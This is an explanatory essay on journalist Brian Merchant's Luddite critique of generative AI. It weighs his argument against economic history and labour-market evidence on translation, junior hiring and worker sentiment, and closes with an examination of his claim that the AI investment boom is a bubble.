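# Brian Merchant on generative AI: the Luddite argument, forecasts about work and the AI boom, and the case against extinction talk

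## Who Brian Merchant is and what the Luddite argument says

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who writes mostly about what tech companies do to workers. He wrote the Los Angeles Times's technology column from early 2023 until January 2024, when the paper laid off more than a fifth of its newsroom, including him. In September 2023 he published *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke selected machines between 1811 and 1816 to resist employers who used them to undercut wages and trade rules. He also runs a newsletter of the same name, which has been his full-time job since February 2025. In it he collects workers' accounts of what AI has done to their jobs. During a residency at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, he wrote a report on the industry's business model. He now writes mainly about generative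 AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request, and often uses the Luddites to explain it.

Most people use "Luddite" to mean someone who fears technology. In May 2026, Senator Chris Murphy urged graduates at Wesleyan University to resist efficiency, then assured them that he was no Luddite. A writer at Salon took this as a sign of how well the insult has lasted. Merchant wants to reclaim the word. "I have become very pro-Luddite," he said in 2023 on *Blood in the Machine*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his book.

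### The history

Merchant says that textile work provided a decent middle-class living before the factories. Stocking knitters, weavers and cloth finishers worked at home or in small shops, often for about 30 hours a week, on machines they knew well enough to modify. In Bateman and Merchant's podcast conversation *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), Merchant explains that the law protected their trades by requiring newcomers to serve a seven-year apprenticeship and cloth to meet set standards of workmanship.

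The first attacks were over the wide frame, a modest invention. An ordinary stocking frame knitted a stocking in one piece. With a wide frame, a worker could quickly make pieces of cloth and stitch them together, but the seam soon gave way. These "cut-ups" took less skill to make, so employers could hire cheaper workers. Splitting or simplifying work so that less skilled and cheaper workers can do it is called deskilling. Merchant says employers ignored the apprenticeship and quality laws, in the spirit of "move fast and break things". At Kimberley, near Nottingham, men destroyed some frames over an allegation that the frames' holder taught the trade without apprenticeship.

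In the cotton mills, deskilling also meant child labour. The book retells the story of a boy named Blincoe who lost the end of a finger in a gear. Working Library's *Blood in the Machine* quotes the passage, in which a doctor dresses the wound and sends him back to work.

Workers tried legal routes first. Parliament had banned unions, so a loose trade organization petitioned it to enforce the existing laws, set a minimum wage and stop employers from paying in goods. Some proposed a tax on machine-made cloth to support workers. Parliament rejected a minimum-wage bill for weavers in 1808 and then, according to Merchant, repealed the old regulations.

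The raids began in Nottinghamshire in 1811. A letter signed by "General Ludd" or "King Ludd", after a mythical apprentice called Ned Ludd, would warn an employer to take down certain machines. If he kept them, men came at night with hammers, broke those machines and left the older kinds alone. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces good evidence of this selectiveness from the Luddites' opponents. A Nottingham magistrate reported in February 1812 that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had been out of work before the trouble started, and that some hosiers (dealers in stockings) had used this to give out work at reduced prices. He thought resentment of these hosiers was the main motive. The raiders also broke frames wider than the old ones, but they seldom touched other property, and when one of them took some cloths at Clifton, somebody returned them the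 next day. They were not always so selective. A reward notice from the same winter concerns five frames broken in the house of George Ball, a framework-knitter at Lenton, all of which had been working at the full price.

In Yorkshire, by contrast, the Luddites were mainly croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand. They objected to gig mills and shearing frames because these machines replaced their skilled labour, as History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* explains. Men who raided a workshop at Linthwaite in March 1812 threatened to blow it up if they came back and found any machinery. The claim that Luddites opposed only certain uses of machines therefore fits Nottingham, where knitters earned their living on frames, better than it fits Yorkshire. Some protesters seem to have objected both to how machines were used and to the machines themselves. Randall, in *Engines of Mischief*, quotes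 a letter that combines a demand for better pay for those who work the machinery with a threat of arson.

The government sent troops, and on 20 March 1812 *The Frame Breaking Act* made breaking a frame a capital crime. The penalties of an earlier Act had proved "ineffectual", according to the new Act's preamble. That spring over a hundred men under George Mellor, a young cropper, attacked the fortified Rawfolds Mill, whose defenders shot at least two of them dead. Mellor and a few others then murdered a factory owner, William Horsfall, and the movement began to lose public sympathy. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for Horsfall's murder, by the count in Executed Today's *1813*. The court sent some convicts to the colonies, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, although Merchant said in his 2023 interview that everybody on trial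 for machine-breaking died.

Reviewers noticed that the book argues for a cause. The Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites* calls it "no disinterested survey", and the New York Times review that appeared in Business Standard as *The Luddites of Big Tech* (2023) says Merchant is keen to present the Luddites as proto-unionist reformers instead of violent revolutionaries. The petitions and the magistrate's letter support that portrait, but Horsfall's murder and Ned Ludd's December 1811 proclamation threatening informers with death do not.

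### The argument

Merchant does not set the thesis out formally. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. A machine does not by itself settle what happens to the people who work with it. That depends on who controls it and what rules bind them.
2. Owners who face no effective law and no organized workforce will tend to use a new machine to cut pay, skill and independence.
3. Later gains to society, even large ones, may not reach the workers who bore the losses.

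Conclusion: workers can have good reason to resist a particular use of a machine, and doing so does not make them enemies of technology.

CPA Canada's review *Rage against the machine* sums up the argument as the claim that the owners of technology are taking your job, not the technology itself. That is too simple, because a weavers' cooperative with power looms could have shared the proceeds fairly and shortened the working day, but it would still have needed far fewer weavers for each yard of cloth. Control of the machines determines who benefits from the labour they save, but it cannot keep every weaver employed unless sales of cloth grow to match.

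The conclusion also doesn't show which form of resistance works. Fear of the Luddites led some factory owners to drop their plans for automation, according to a Portside review of the book, but the movement still lost.

### The economists' objection

People have argued against the Luddites since the time of the riots. In a handbill that circulated in Manchester in March 1812, a writer who signed as "An Old Weaver" told spinners and weavers that machinery had quadrupled employment in their trades. The writer compared the rioters to ferrymen who rioted against a new bridge, and asked what right anybody had to stop thousands from buying cheap goods.

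Modern economic history gives the Old Weaver considerable support. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by around 1795. Cheap yarn increased the demand for weaving, so former spinners took up the hand loom, and weavers enjoyed a golden age from about 1780 to 1800. This is awkward for Merchant, who describes the textile workers' good life as a tradition of some 200 years, because cotton weavers owed the best of it to an earlier round of automation. Wages also rose in the long run. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, finds that output per worker in Britain grew by 90% between 1840 and 1900, and real wages by 123%.

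Merchant grants part of this. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, he said that the story of eventual prosperity is true "in some regards", but that decades of child labour and injury came first, and that the factory left most people working under a manager ever after. Allen's figures show how long the wait was. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%, and sixty years is longer than a working life. Hand-loom weavers did far worse than the average, as the wage series in Acemoglu and Johnson show:

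| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers, weekly pay in old pence | 240 | 99 |
| Hand-loom weavers, number | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Factory workers, weekly pay in old pence | 121 | 124 |
| Factory workers, number | 90,000 | 126,000 |

Weavers' pay, adjusted for prices, fell by more than half. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Few weavers could move into factory weaving, which had only about 11,000 jobs in 1820.

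It is less clear how much of this the power loom caused. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, compared with more than 200,000 hand-loom weavers, and pay was already falling steeply. According to the Portside review, a Lancashire weaver's weekly wage dropped from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 in 1811. War had disrupted trade, and the weavers of Royton blamed it for their distress in 1808. Weaving was also easy to learn, so newcomers kept entering the trade. Merchant knows that there were few looms and speaks of the "long shadow" they cast. That may well explain the anger, but it cannot explain much of the early fall in pay.

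Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the national picture as well. On newer estimates, output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840. Crafts puts the rise in real wages at 18% using Allen's own price index, and cites rival estimates of 35% and 46.5% from two other studies. Allen has labour's share of national income falling from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, but Crafts calculates that it rose slightly, to 60.2%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of prices. Allen adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought. To calculate income shares, Crafts adjusts wages for the prices of what Britain produced, including exports such as cotton cloth, whose prices were falling fast. Crafts concludes that productivity grew slowly and that workers kept their usual share of the small gains.

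Crafts's correction weakens the claim that factory owners took all the gains of the Industrial Revolution. It does little to change the account of the weavers, whose collapse in pay Acemoglu and Johnson call "incontrovertible". Merchant's argument requires only that a large group of people lost out and received no compensation.

The economists Acemoglu and Johnson also come close to Merchant's thesis. They recall that David Ricardo, a founder of their discipline, assured Parliament in 1819 that machines would not reduce employers' need for workers, then changed his mind in print two years later. They argue that workers gain when technology creates new tasks for people, or at least enough hiring in related trades, and when workers have the power to claim a share. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote. Merchant makes the point about power but says much less about new tasks,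 without which even a strong union ends up bargaining over a shrinking payroll.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The parallel is closest in creative work. Many magazine illustrators pay the rent by making images for company presentations and internal publications. Merchant told Bateman that a picture 60% or 70% as good as theirs will do for those uses. Like the cut-up stockings, such pictures are worse but cheap enough to take the trade. A machine can also weaken workers before it replaces them, as the few power looms of 1811 did. Merchant describes managers who let staff know that they have "the AI waiting at the gate" in case anyone thinks of asking for a raise.

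Merchant's clearest example of evaded rules is Uber, which got around taxi licensing by calling itself a technology company. The nearest equivalent for generative AI is the use of artists' work as training data, but the law on that is in dispute, whereas the apprenticeship rules were clearly in force.

The comparison is weak on quality, because the cut-up stocking never got much better, while AI models improve from year to year. An objection based on shoddy output therefore loses force with each release. The power loom is a better match because it also improved. In the first decade of the nineteenth century it was hardly faster than a hand loom, but by the mid-1820s its advantage was as much as 7.5 to 1, according to figures Acemoglu and Johnson quote. The weavers' case suggests that the power of a technology matters a great deal, although Merchant says this has never really been the question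 in automation. The weavers could hang on at falling pay while the power loom was poor, but their trade had no future once it became good.

AI also affects many more occupations at once, including translators, programmers and illustrators. In the Luddites' day, widespread mechanization was limited to one industry, cotton, which made up 7–8% of the British economy. Workers displaced by AI may have fewer other jobs to move into than the spinners had, or growth across so many trades may create new work. We can't tell which from the history of cotton.

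The Luddites were also defending an independence that most workers today no longer have. Weavers sold cloth rather than their labour, and they dreaded having to "stand at their command", meaning the overseer's. Office employees already work under that kind of command. Freelance translators and illustrators are closer to the craftsmen of 1811. Unlike the Luddites, today's employees have the vote and the legal right to form a union.

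Bateman pressed two more objections. The first was that consumers gain from cheap translation as they once gained from cheap cloth. Merchant called that the "million dollar question" and had no general answer, though he welcomes AI where it opens a new market, such as reading menus for tourists in Japan who would never have hired an interpreter. The second was that China will race ahead if America holds back. Merchant admitted that the Luddite comparison "falls apart a little bit" here, because no rival nation was racing England to build power looms, but he dismissed the worry as at least 90% specious. His reasons concerned the motives of AI companies and America's current use of AI in war more than what a Chinese lead would mean.

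### What Merchant's Luddism recommends

Merchant says he has no detailed programme. He wants workers to have a real say in how employers bring in technology, a "third road" between refusing it and accepting it on management's terms. He names the union contract as the practical tool for this.

Merchant's example in 2023 was Hollywood. When the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, went on strike that May, it demanded that AI neither write scripts nor supply the source material for them. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about the technology, according to National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023). Merchant called the writers' red line Luddism. He said they feared that a studio would have AI churn out a script and then pay a writer less to edit it. Carpenter's *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract* reports that the strike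 lasted 148 days.

The settlement addressed that manoeuvre directly. Under its terms, which WGA's *Know Your Rights* sets out, nothing that AI produces counts as literary material. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must disclose that the material came from AI, and must treat the writer as the first writer instead of paying only a rewrite fee. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* explains that a studio cannot require a writer to use AI, although a writer may choose to if the studio agrees. Studios can still generate scripts, but they lose the saving on wages that made the idea attractive. This is close to what the Nottingham knitters wanted when they targeted hosiers who paid less than the full price.

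Even people who sympathized with the writers disagreed about the AI terms. Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) supported the strike over pay but rejected the demands about AI. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the deal would be a model for other creative industries.

In April 2026, members ratified a new contract, with 90.38% in favour, that keeps all the 2023 protections until May 2030 (WGA, 2026). Studios must now also notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, though the guild can only request a discussion about payment. The WGA also mentions an industry contraction that has reduced the number of jobs. It does not blame AI for this, but the loss of jobs points to a limit of the method, since a contract that protects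 the price of a script cannot make a studio commission one.

Contract terms on AI are also hard to enforce. Merchant's other example is the PEN Guild, a journalists' union whose contract requires management to give notice before it uses AI in ways that seriously affect members' work. Management broke that term, he says, and the union had to fight over it. He also concedes that far fewer American workplaces have a union than 50 or 60 years ago. Many of the illustrators and translators in his reporting work freelance, with no single employer to strike against.

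## Does AI make jobs worse or make them disappear?

Merchant's main claim about generative AI is that it degrades work. A job that has lost pay, skill, security or satisfaction still counts as one job in the employment figures, so strong figures do not refute this claim. But he has also said that people are losing work to AI altogether, and the figures can be used to test that.

### What Merchant has claimed since 2023

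In a March 2023 column, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Merchant expected generative AI to devalue copywriters, coders and artists more than replace them.

By May 2025 he sounded more alarmed. "The AI jobs crisis is here, now," he wrote in his newsletter. He described it as "a series of management decisions" by executives who wanted to cut labour costs and consolidate control, and said it was nothing like a robot jobs apocalypse. The signs he listed were "attrition in creative industries, the declining income of freelance artists, writers, and illustrators", and companies' inclination "to simply hire fewer human workers". Hiring fewer people is a form of replacement, since a job disappears when a company uses AI for work it would have hired a graduate to do, even if it lays nobody off.

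Merchant was more guarded in his July 2026 conversation with Bateman. He said the effects were "all over the place", with falling wages and satisfaction in some trades and "some job and task replacement outright". He would not call AI useless, since it can plainly write code. He didn't know whether in ten years it would be the foundation of the average corporate office or something more peripheral.

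In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, published in September, Merchant (2026) noted that AI executives had been forecasting mass job losses for three years and asked where those losses were. He answered that an apocalypse of a sort had arrived, but that AI had not replaced workers by the tens of millions and was "mostly making them miserable".

These statements are broadly consistent but hard to check for accuracy, because Merchant gives no dates and almost no numbers. The one number he gives is a very high threshold for replacement, so AI could eliminate several million jobs and his September sentence would still be true.

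### How a translator becomes a checker

Translation is the best-documented case of the process Merchant describes. Agencies used to pay freelancers to translate subtitles from scratch. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many agencies now pay them to correct a draft produced by software, a job the agencies call machine translation post-editing. The agencies expect correcting to be much faster than translating, so they have cut their rates. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and now offers $1.50. At the new rate, a translator has to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour.

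Checking a machine translation thoroughly may be no faster than translating from scratch. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the newspaper that he has to examine the original and the machine's version side by side, which he finds "two or three times harder" than translating. A translator who checks this carefully at half the old rate loses at least half of their hourly pay, and working faster to make up the difference means missing errors.

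Merchant gave Bateman the same account and called it "classic de-skilling", as with the wide frame. Once the job is editing a draft, a manager can say it no longer needs a skilled translator and lower the wage. The translator also can't easily refuse, because the agency can find a cheaper checker or do without one.

The Financial Times found that many experienced translators refuse to correct machine translations, that less skilled people take the work instead, and that more companies are beginning to drop the human check because they are satisfied with the raw output. Here, worsening jobs seem to be a stage on the way to replacement. Merchant left out that possibility in September when he contrasted miserable workers with replaced ones.

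The US figures in the same article show both. Translators' share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak, and for the first time their typical pay is consistently below the average for the whole economy. Those figures cover only employees. For freelancers, the best indicator is the number of new translation projects on the major online marketplaces, which fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

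Generative AI cannot explain all of this, because translators' relative pay began to fall around 2010, when Google Translate became popular. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where more people used Google Translate. They checked the result with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts use of the app without otherwise affecting translators' jobs. This check makes it more plausible that the app caused the weaker employment.

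In the Financial Times's account, AI took over the typing for experienced software developers and left them more of the design, judgement and coordination that they enjoy, whereas in translation it took over the creative part and left the routine. This difference complicates Merchant's view that who controls a machine determines how it affects workers, because most developers have no more control over the software than translators do. Bargaining power may still explain some of the gap, since it is harder for a company to push down a senior engineer's pay than a freelancer's abroad. Merchant has also heard from coders who find supervising AI's code less satisfying than writing their own.

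### Duolingo

Merchant's main example in May 2025 was the language-learning company Duolingo. On 28 April its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that it would be "AI-first". The memo, quoted by chorrocks in *Virtual Intelligence and the Pink Slip*, said that Duolingo would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle" and would consider AI use in hiring and performance reviews. Merritt reported that von Ahn preferred "occasional small hits on quality" to moving slowly, openly accepting the kind of trade-off that produced the cut-up stocking.

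The memo drew a backlash that surprised von Ahn. Fortune (2025) reported that by August he was saying the memo had not given enough context and that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee.

His assurance does not contradict Merchant's reporting, which was about contractors. A former contractor told Merchant that Duolingo had cut about 10% of its contractors at the end of 2023 and cut more in October 2024. It cut translators first and then writers, and AI took over their work. Contractors can lose their income without any company announcing a layoff. Fortune also cites a 2025 MIT report that found AI was mainly displacing offshore roles rather than full-time domestic jobs. If that is right, the first losses fell largely outside the statistics that most American economists use.

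The case fits the May 2025 claim well. But these contractors lost the work altogether, so it is a rather poor fit for the idea that AI devalues people more than it replaces them.

### The rival forecasts

The best-known forecast of AI replacing workers comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. "It sounds crazy, and people just don't believe it," he said (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

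There is a good case for taking Amodei's forecast seriously. Junior staff do much of the work that follows written procedures, which language models learn most easily. An employer can stop hiring juniors without the cost and bad publicity of dismissing anyone, so the effect could grow for years before it showed up in layoffs. The models have also improved enormously since Amodei spoke. Merchant asks where the apocalypse is, but the forecast's five years run until 2030, so it is too early to count its absence against Amodei.

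Merchant answers that such forecasts help to sell labour-saving software to managers. That is a reason to distrust Amodei's motives, but he could still be right about what the software will do. In an interview that the AI Now Institute reposted, Merchant also spoke of a "wide gulf" between what chief executives predict and "what's actually happening on the ground", which is a fair description of most workplaces so far.

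Many economists see little effect on overall employment. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, who co-wrote a study that found no visible effect on earnings, told Fortune (2025) that the change was "a much smaller and much slower transition" than the technology's potential would suggest. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* also describes the aggregate effect as muted, but cites growing evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, explains that AI could reduce or increase total employment, because it can replace workers whose tasks it automates but can also raise productivity and so increase the demand for labour.

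Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered a reason for the slowness in November 2026. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on institutions than on what the models can do. On this view, a model may be able to do a job long before an employer has reorganized the work, decided who is responsible for mistakes and learned to trust the output. That would explain why very capable models have had small aggregate effects. The explanation works less well for subtitling, where an agency could change its whole arrangement with freelancers by sending them a new price list.

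### What the payroll data show

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up, and compared employment in more and less exposed occupations.

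Overall, they found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The youngest workers are the exception. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. That puts young people's employment in exposed jobs 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), which is the headline figure. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and the declines are in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where people use it more to complement their own work.

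This supports Merchant's remark about companies hiring fewer people and gives Amodei's forecast some early support. It fits poorly with the claim that AI mostly degrades jobs, because base pay has hardly changed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the results, notes that base pay leaves out bonuses and equity, and pay is only one part of a job's quality. Still, the visible change for salaried staff so far is that there are fewer jobs while pay has held steady, roughly the reverse of what has happened to subtitle translators.

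Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much. The sample also leaves out freelancers and part-time workers, so it provides very little evidence about most of the people in Merchant's newsletter.

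French evidence is similar but milder. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and links it to remote work, since jobs people can do from home are easier to automate.

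The first of those numbers should not be read as 75,000 lost jobs a year. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts are ending, and that total employment at firms which report intensive AI use does not differ significantly from that at other firms. When fewer people leave, a company can hire less without shrinking, but the drop in hiring still hurts young people looking for a first job.

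### AI washing

Companies have reasons to misreport the cause of layoffs, so their announcements may not show how many jobs AI has replaced. Blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons is called AI washing. Investors may prefer hearing about automation to hearing about weak sales or earlier over-hiring. Merchant pointed out to Bateman that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says many companies do it. DG Trésor also reports that firms sometimes use AI as a pretext for layoffs. October 2025 was the worst October for American layoffs in over two decades, and employers blamed AI for many of the cuts. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) urged similar caution about those layoffs.

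AI washing, in which companies blame AI for job cuts it didn't cause, is a problem for those who predict mass replacement because it means the announced totals of jobs lost to AI are too high. But the announcements also leave out companies that quietly stop hiring, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Merchant's May 2025 post counted the mass firing of federal employees in the name of an "AI-first strategy" as part of the AI jobs crisis. He can argue that whether AI could do the work doesn't matter, because managers used it to justify the cuts. That is reasonable if the excuse made the cuts easier to carry out. But if an agency or company would have dismissed the same people anyway, AI did not cause them to lose their jobs, and restricting it would not have saved them. Merchant needs to show in each case that the excuse made a difference, and he rarely does.

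Some layoffs fall between these cases. Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, told Fortune that he laid off 80% of his staff because they weren't adapting to AI fast enough. AI was the reason, but it had not taken over their work. Glassdoor's *Worklife Trends 2026* (2026) notes that other companies have cut staff to free up money for AI products.

Total layoffs, which are counted regardless of the stated reason, show no general surge. Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, cites official figures of about 1.69 million American layoffs and discharges in April 2026, slightly below the average before the pandemic. But in the information sector, which includes media and technology, the layoff rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 2% in 2026.

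### What workers report

Merchant's own evidence is mostly testimony from workers. He asks them to send in their stories for *AI Killed My Job*, a series in his newsletter, and has now heard from hundreds. The series covers tech workers, translators and artists, and in one instalment 12 copywriters describe the collapse of their trade. Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, highlights a writer who went from feeling valued to editing AI output and still struggles with self-worth.

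Merchant admits that the sample is "a little bit self selecting". That understates the problem, because a series with that title is unlikely to attract people who like their new tools. The accounts can't show how common the harm is, but they are much better evidence of how it happens, since workers can describe the order of events: the new software arrives, they are told to edit its drafts, their rate falls, and then the client stops contacting them. The Financial Times interviewed translators separately and heard much the same, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to whom Merchant asked.

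Glassdoor examined a far larger sample, 6.4 million reviews by American employees, and found that mentions of AI had more than tripled in the year to May 2026. Among the reviews that mentioned AI, the share that were positive about it fell from 55% in 2025 to 43% in 2026, while the negative share rose from 41% to 53%. Insurance claims adjusters, who investigate claims and decide what the insurer should pay, were the most hostile, with 98% of their comments critical. Claims Journal (2026) quotes a complaint about spending 15 to 20 minutes at a time correcting AI's mistakes.

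Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, takes these figures as evidence that workers' views of AI depend on how much power they have. Directors and other leaders were the most positive, and he argues that people like AI at work when they can decide how to use it and feel safe from replacement and surveillance. He adds that bosses rarely suffer for an error in an AI-written memo, whereas an accountant must answer for every number. Only 20% of the critical comments were about replacement. Another 14% were about employers forcing AI tools on staff and 10% about surveillance or AI-written communications, as one would expect if AI were making jobs worse.

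But the figures show less misery than he suggests. Glassdoor counts a mention as negative if it appears under "Cons", so the critical comments include the 9% that complain that employers are moving too slowly on AI. Software engineers, whose work is highly exposed to AI, were more positive than negative. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports a separate analysis in which employees were most negative where leaders' talk about AI outpaced its use. Some of the anger may therefore be at hype more than at the tools.

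The strongest evidence against Merchant comes from a Glassdoor analysis that his September posts do not discuss. Glassdoor used 7.25 million reviews to compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with all others, before and after the arrival of language models. It found no statistically significant difference in overall satisfaction or in ratings of career opportunities, even for people early in their careers. If AI were mostly making workers miserable, one would expect satisfaction in the most exposed occupations to be falling behind by now. However, the analysis pools the years from 2022 to 2026, which could hide a recent drop. It would also miss a decline that affected everyone equally, and Glassdoor thinks worry about AI has spread well beyond the exposed jobs. Even so, the result makes general misery less likely than a growing dislike of how employers talk about and impose AI,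 with severe harm in a few trades.

### Data that would separate the two

The best test would follow individual workers, including freelancers, before and after their employer or main client adopted AI. If AI degrades a job, the same people will stay in it, but their real hourly pay will fall behind that of similar workers elsewhere, or they will spend more of the day checking output and have less say over it. If AI replaces them, the total hours employers pay for will fall, and those who remain may earn as much as before.

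Average pay can be a misleading measure of whether jobs are getting worse. When a company stops hiring juniors, its average salary rises even if nobody gets a raise. When experienced translators leave and cheaper ones replace them, the average rate falls further than any one person's pay. For freelancers, researchers would need to know the hours spent on each project as well as the fee, because someone who works faster may charge less per project without earning less per hour.

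Labour's share of national income is a poor substitute for such data. A fall in the US share would be consistent with Merchant's account, but it could also be caused by weaker unions, higher profits in a few large companies or growth in industries that employ few people.

Job quality needs to be measured separately from job losses. Researchers could survey the same workers each year and ask how much time they spend correcting AI, whether they are allowed to decline to use it, and whether a manager has mentioned it when discussing pay. The last question would test Merchant's claim about bargaining, which can't be tested with payroll records.

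## Is the AI boom a bubble?

In Merchant's account, managers gain bargaining power from AI software whose makers spend far more than they earn. Merchant thinks the AI boom is a bubble, meaning that asset prices and investment are far higher than later earnings will justify and will fall sharply.

### A company without a business model

*AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, starts from a spring 2019 interview in which Sam Altman was asked how OpenAI would make money. Altman answered, "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". OpenAI had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. Such a system is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

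Merchant attributes this to cheap money. Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, after seven years of near-zero interest rates had led investors to value scale and a good story above profit. Then rates rose, crypto and the metaverse failed, and the technology industry badly needed a hit. ChatGPT became one in late 2022, apparently to OpenAI's surprise, since its board learned of the launch from Twitter. But running the models was so expensive that OpenAI needed a lot of revenue quickly. It sold a premium subscription, developer access and company licences. The consulting firm PwC bought 101,000 licences.

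Merchant argues that corporate sales became the core of the business and that OpenAI was really selling managers lower labour costs: "Reduce tasks, use as leverage, replace jobs, increase attrition." In his view, AGI is the old dream of a factory without workers, and its promise kept investors and customers paying while the products fell short.

The history is well documented, but Merchant's argument from timing is weaker. He says OpenAI has mostly invoked AGI at crucial moments in its fundraising, such as its 2019 restructuring and the $1 billion deal with Microsoft that followed. But he also notes that OpenAI did not mention AGI when it announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in January 2023. OpenAI has also called AGI its mission since 2018, so it will bring AGI up in many announcements whether or not it needs money.

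A company can also start without a business model and become profitable later. Uber, one of Merchant's earlier examples of companies that sold a story before they made a profit, made its first annual operating profit in 2023.

The report closes with two forecasts. The first is that "by all appearances, another tech bubble is being rapidly inflated", and that a crash could do damage far beyond Silicon Valley. The second is that if companies find generative AI does too little for revenue (apparently their own), "it's easy to see a mass dismissal of the technology among corporate firms" once trial periods end and the hype fades. Merchant gives no date for either forecast, and in the second he says only that the outcome is easy to imagine.

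A "collapse" of AI could mean that the technology stops improving, that customers leave, or that asset prices crash. Any of these can happen without the others. After March 2000, the Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value while internet use kept growing.

The technology has kept improving. Merchant wrote in December 2024 that there had been "no new major technology advancements released for months". That was doubtful even then, because in September OpenAI had released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Models have since gone from answering questions to carrying out long programming jobs on their own.

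### The $600 billion calculation

Merchant's most striking number came from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had itself invested in OpenAI. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner there, estimated how much customers would have to spend on AI to pay for the data centres that companies were building. Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* sets out the method:

1. Take the forecast annual revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. The total implies about $150 billion.
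2. Double it, because chips are only half the cost of a data centre. The rest goes on energy, buildings, backup generators and so on.
3. Double it again, because the business that buys the computing power needs a gross margin of about 50%.

That comes to $600 billion. OpenAI, by far the largest seller of generative AI, had annualized revenue of $3.4 billion (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year). Cahn generously assumed that ten large technology companies each had $5 billion or $10 billion of new AI revenue, added a few more, and still found a $500 billion shortfall.

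Merchant describes the $600 billion as the annual revenue the industry would need to sustain its rate of investment. Cahn's *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026) specifies that the figure is the revenue needed over the whole life of the equipment bought in one year. The two amounts are equal if the industry has invested at a constant rate for years, because it must then earn back one year's spending each year. Early in a boom, however, most of the equipment has only just started generating revenue, so comparing the $600 billion with a single year's revenue exaggerates the shortfall.

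Cahn's July 2026 update raises the requirement to $1.5 trillion for this year's investment and to roughly $3 trillion for everything built since ChatGPT. The large cloud companies are expected to spend about $750 billion on data centres in 2026, and doubling that also gives $1.5 trillion. Goldman Sachs's baseline for 2026 is similar, at $765 billion, though it is based on estimates of chip sales and does not try to forecast demand for AI.

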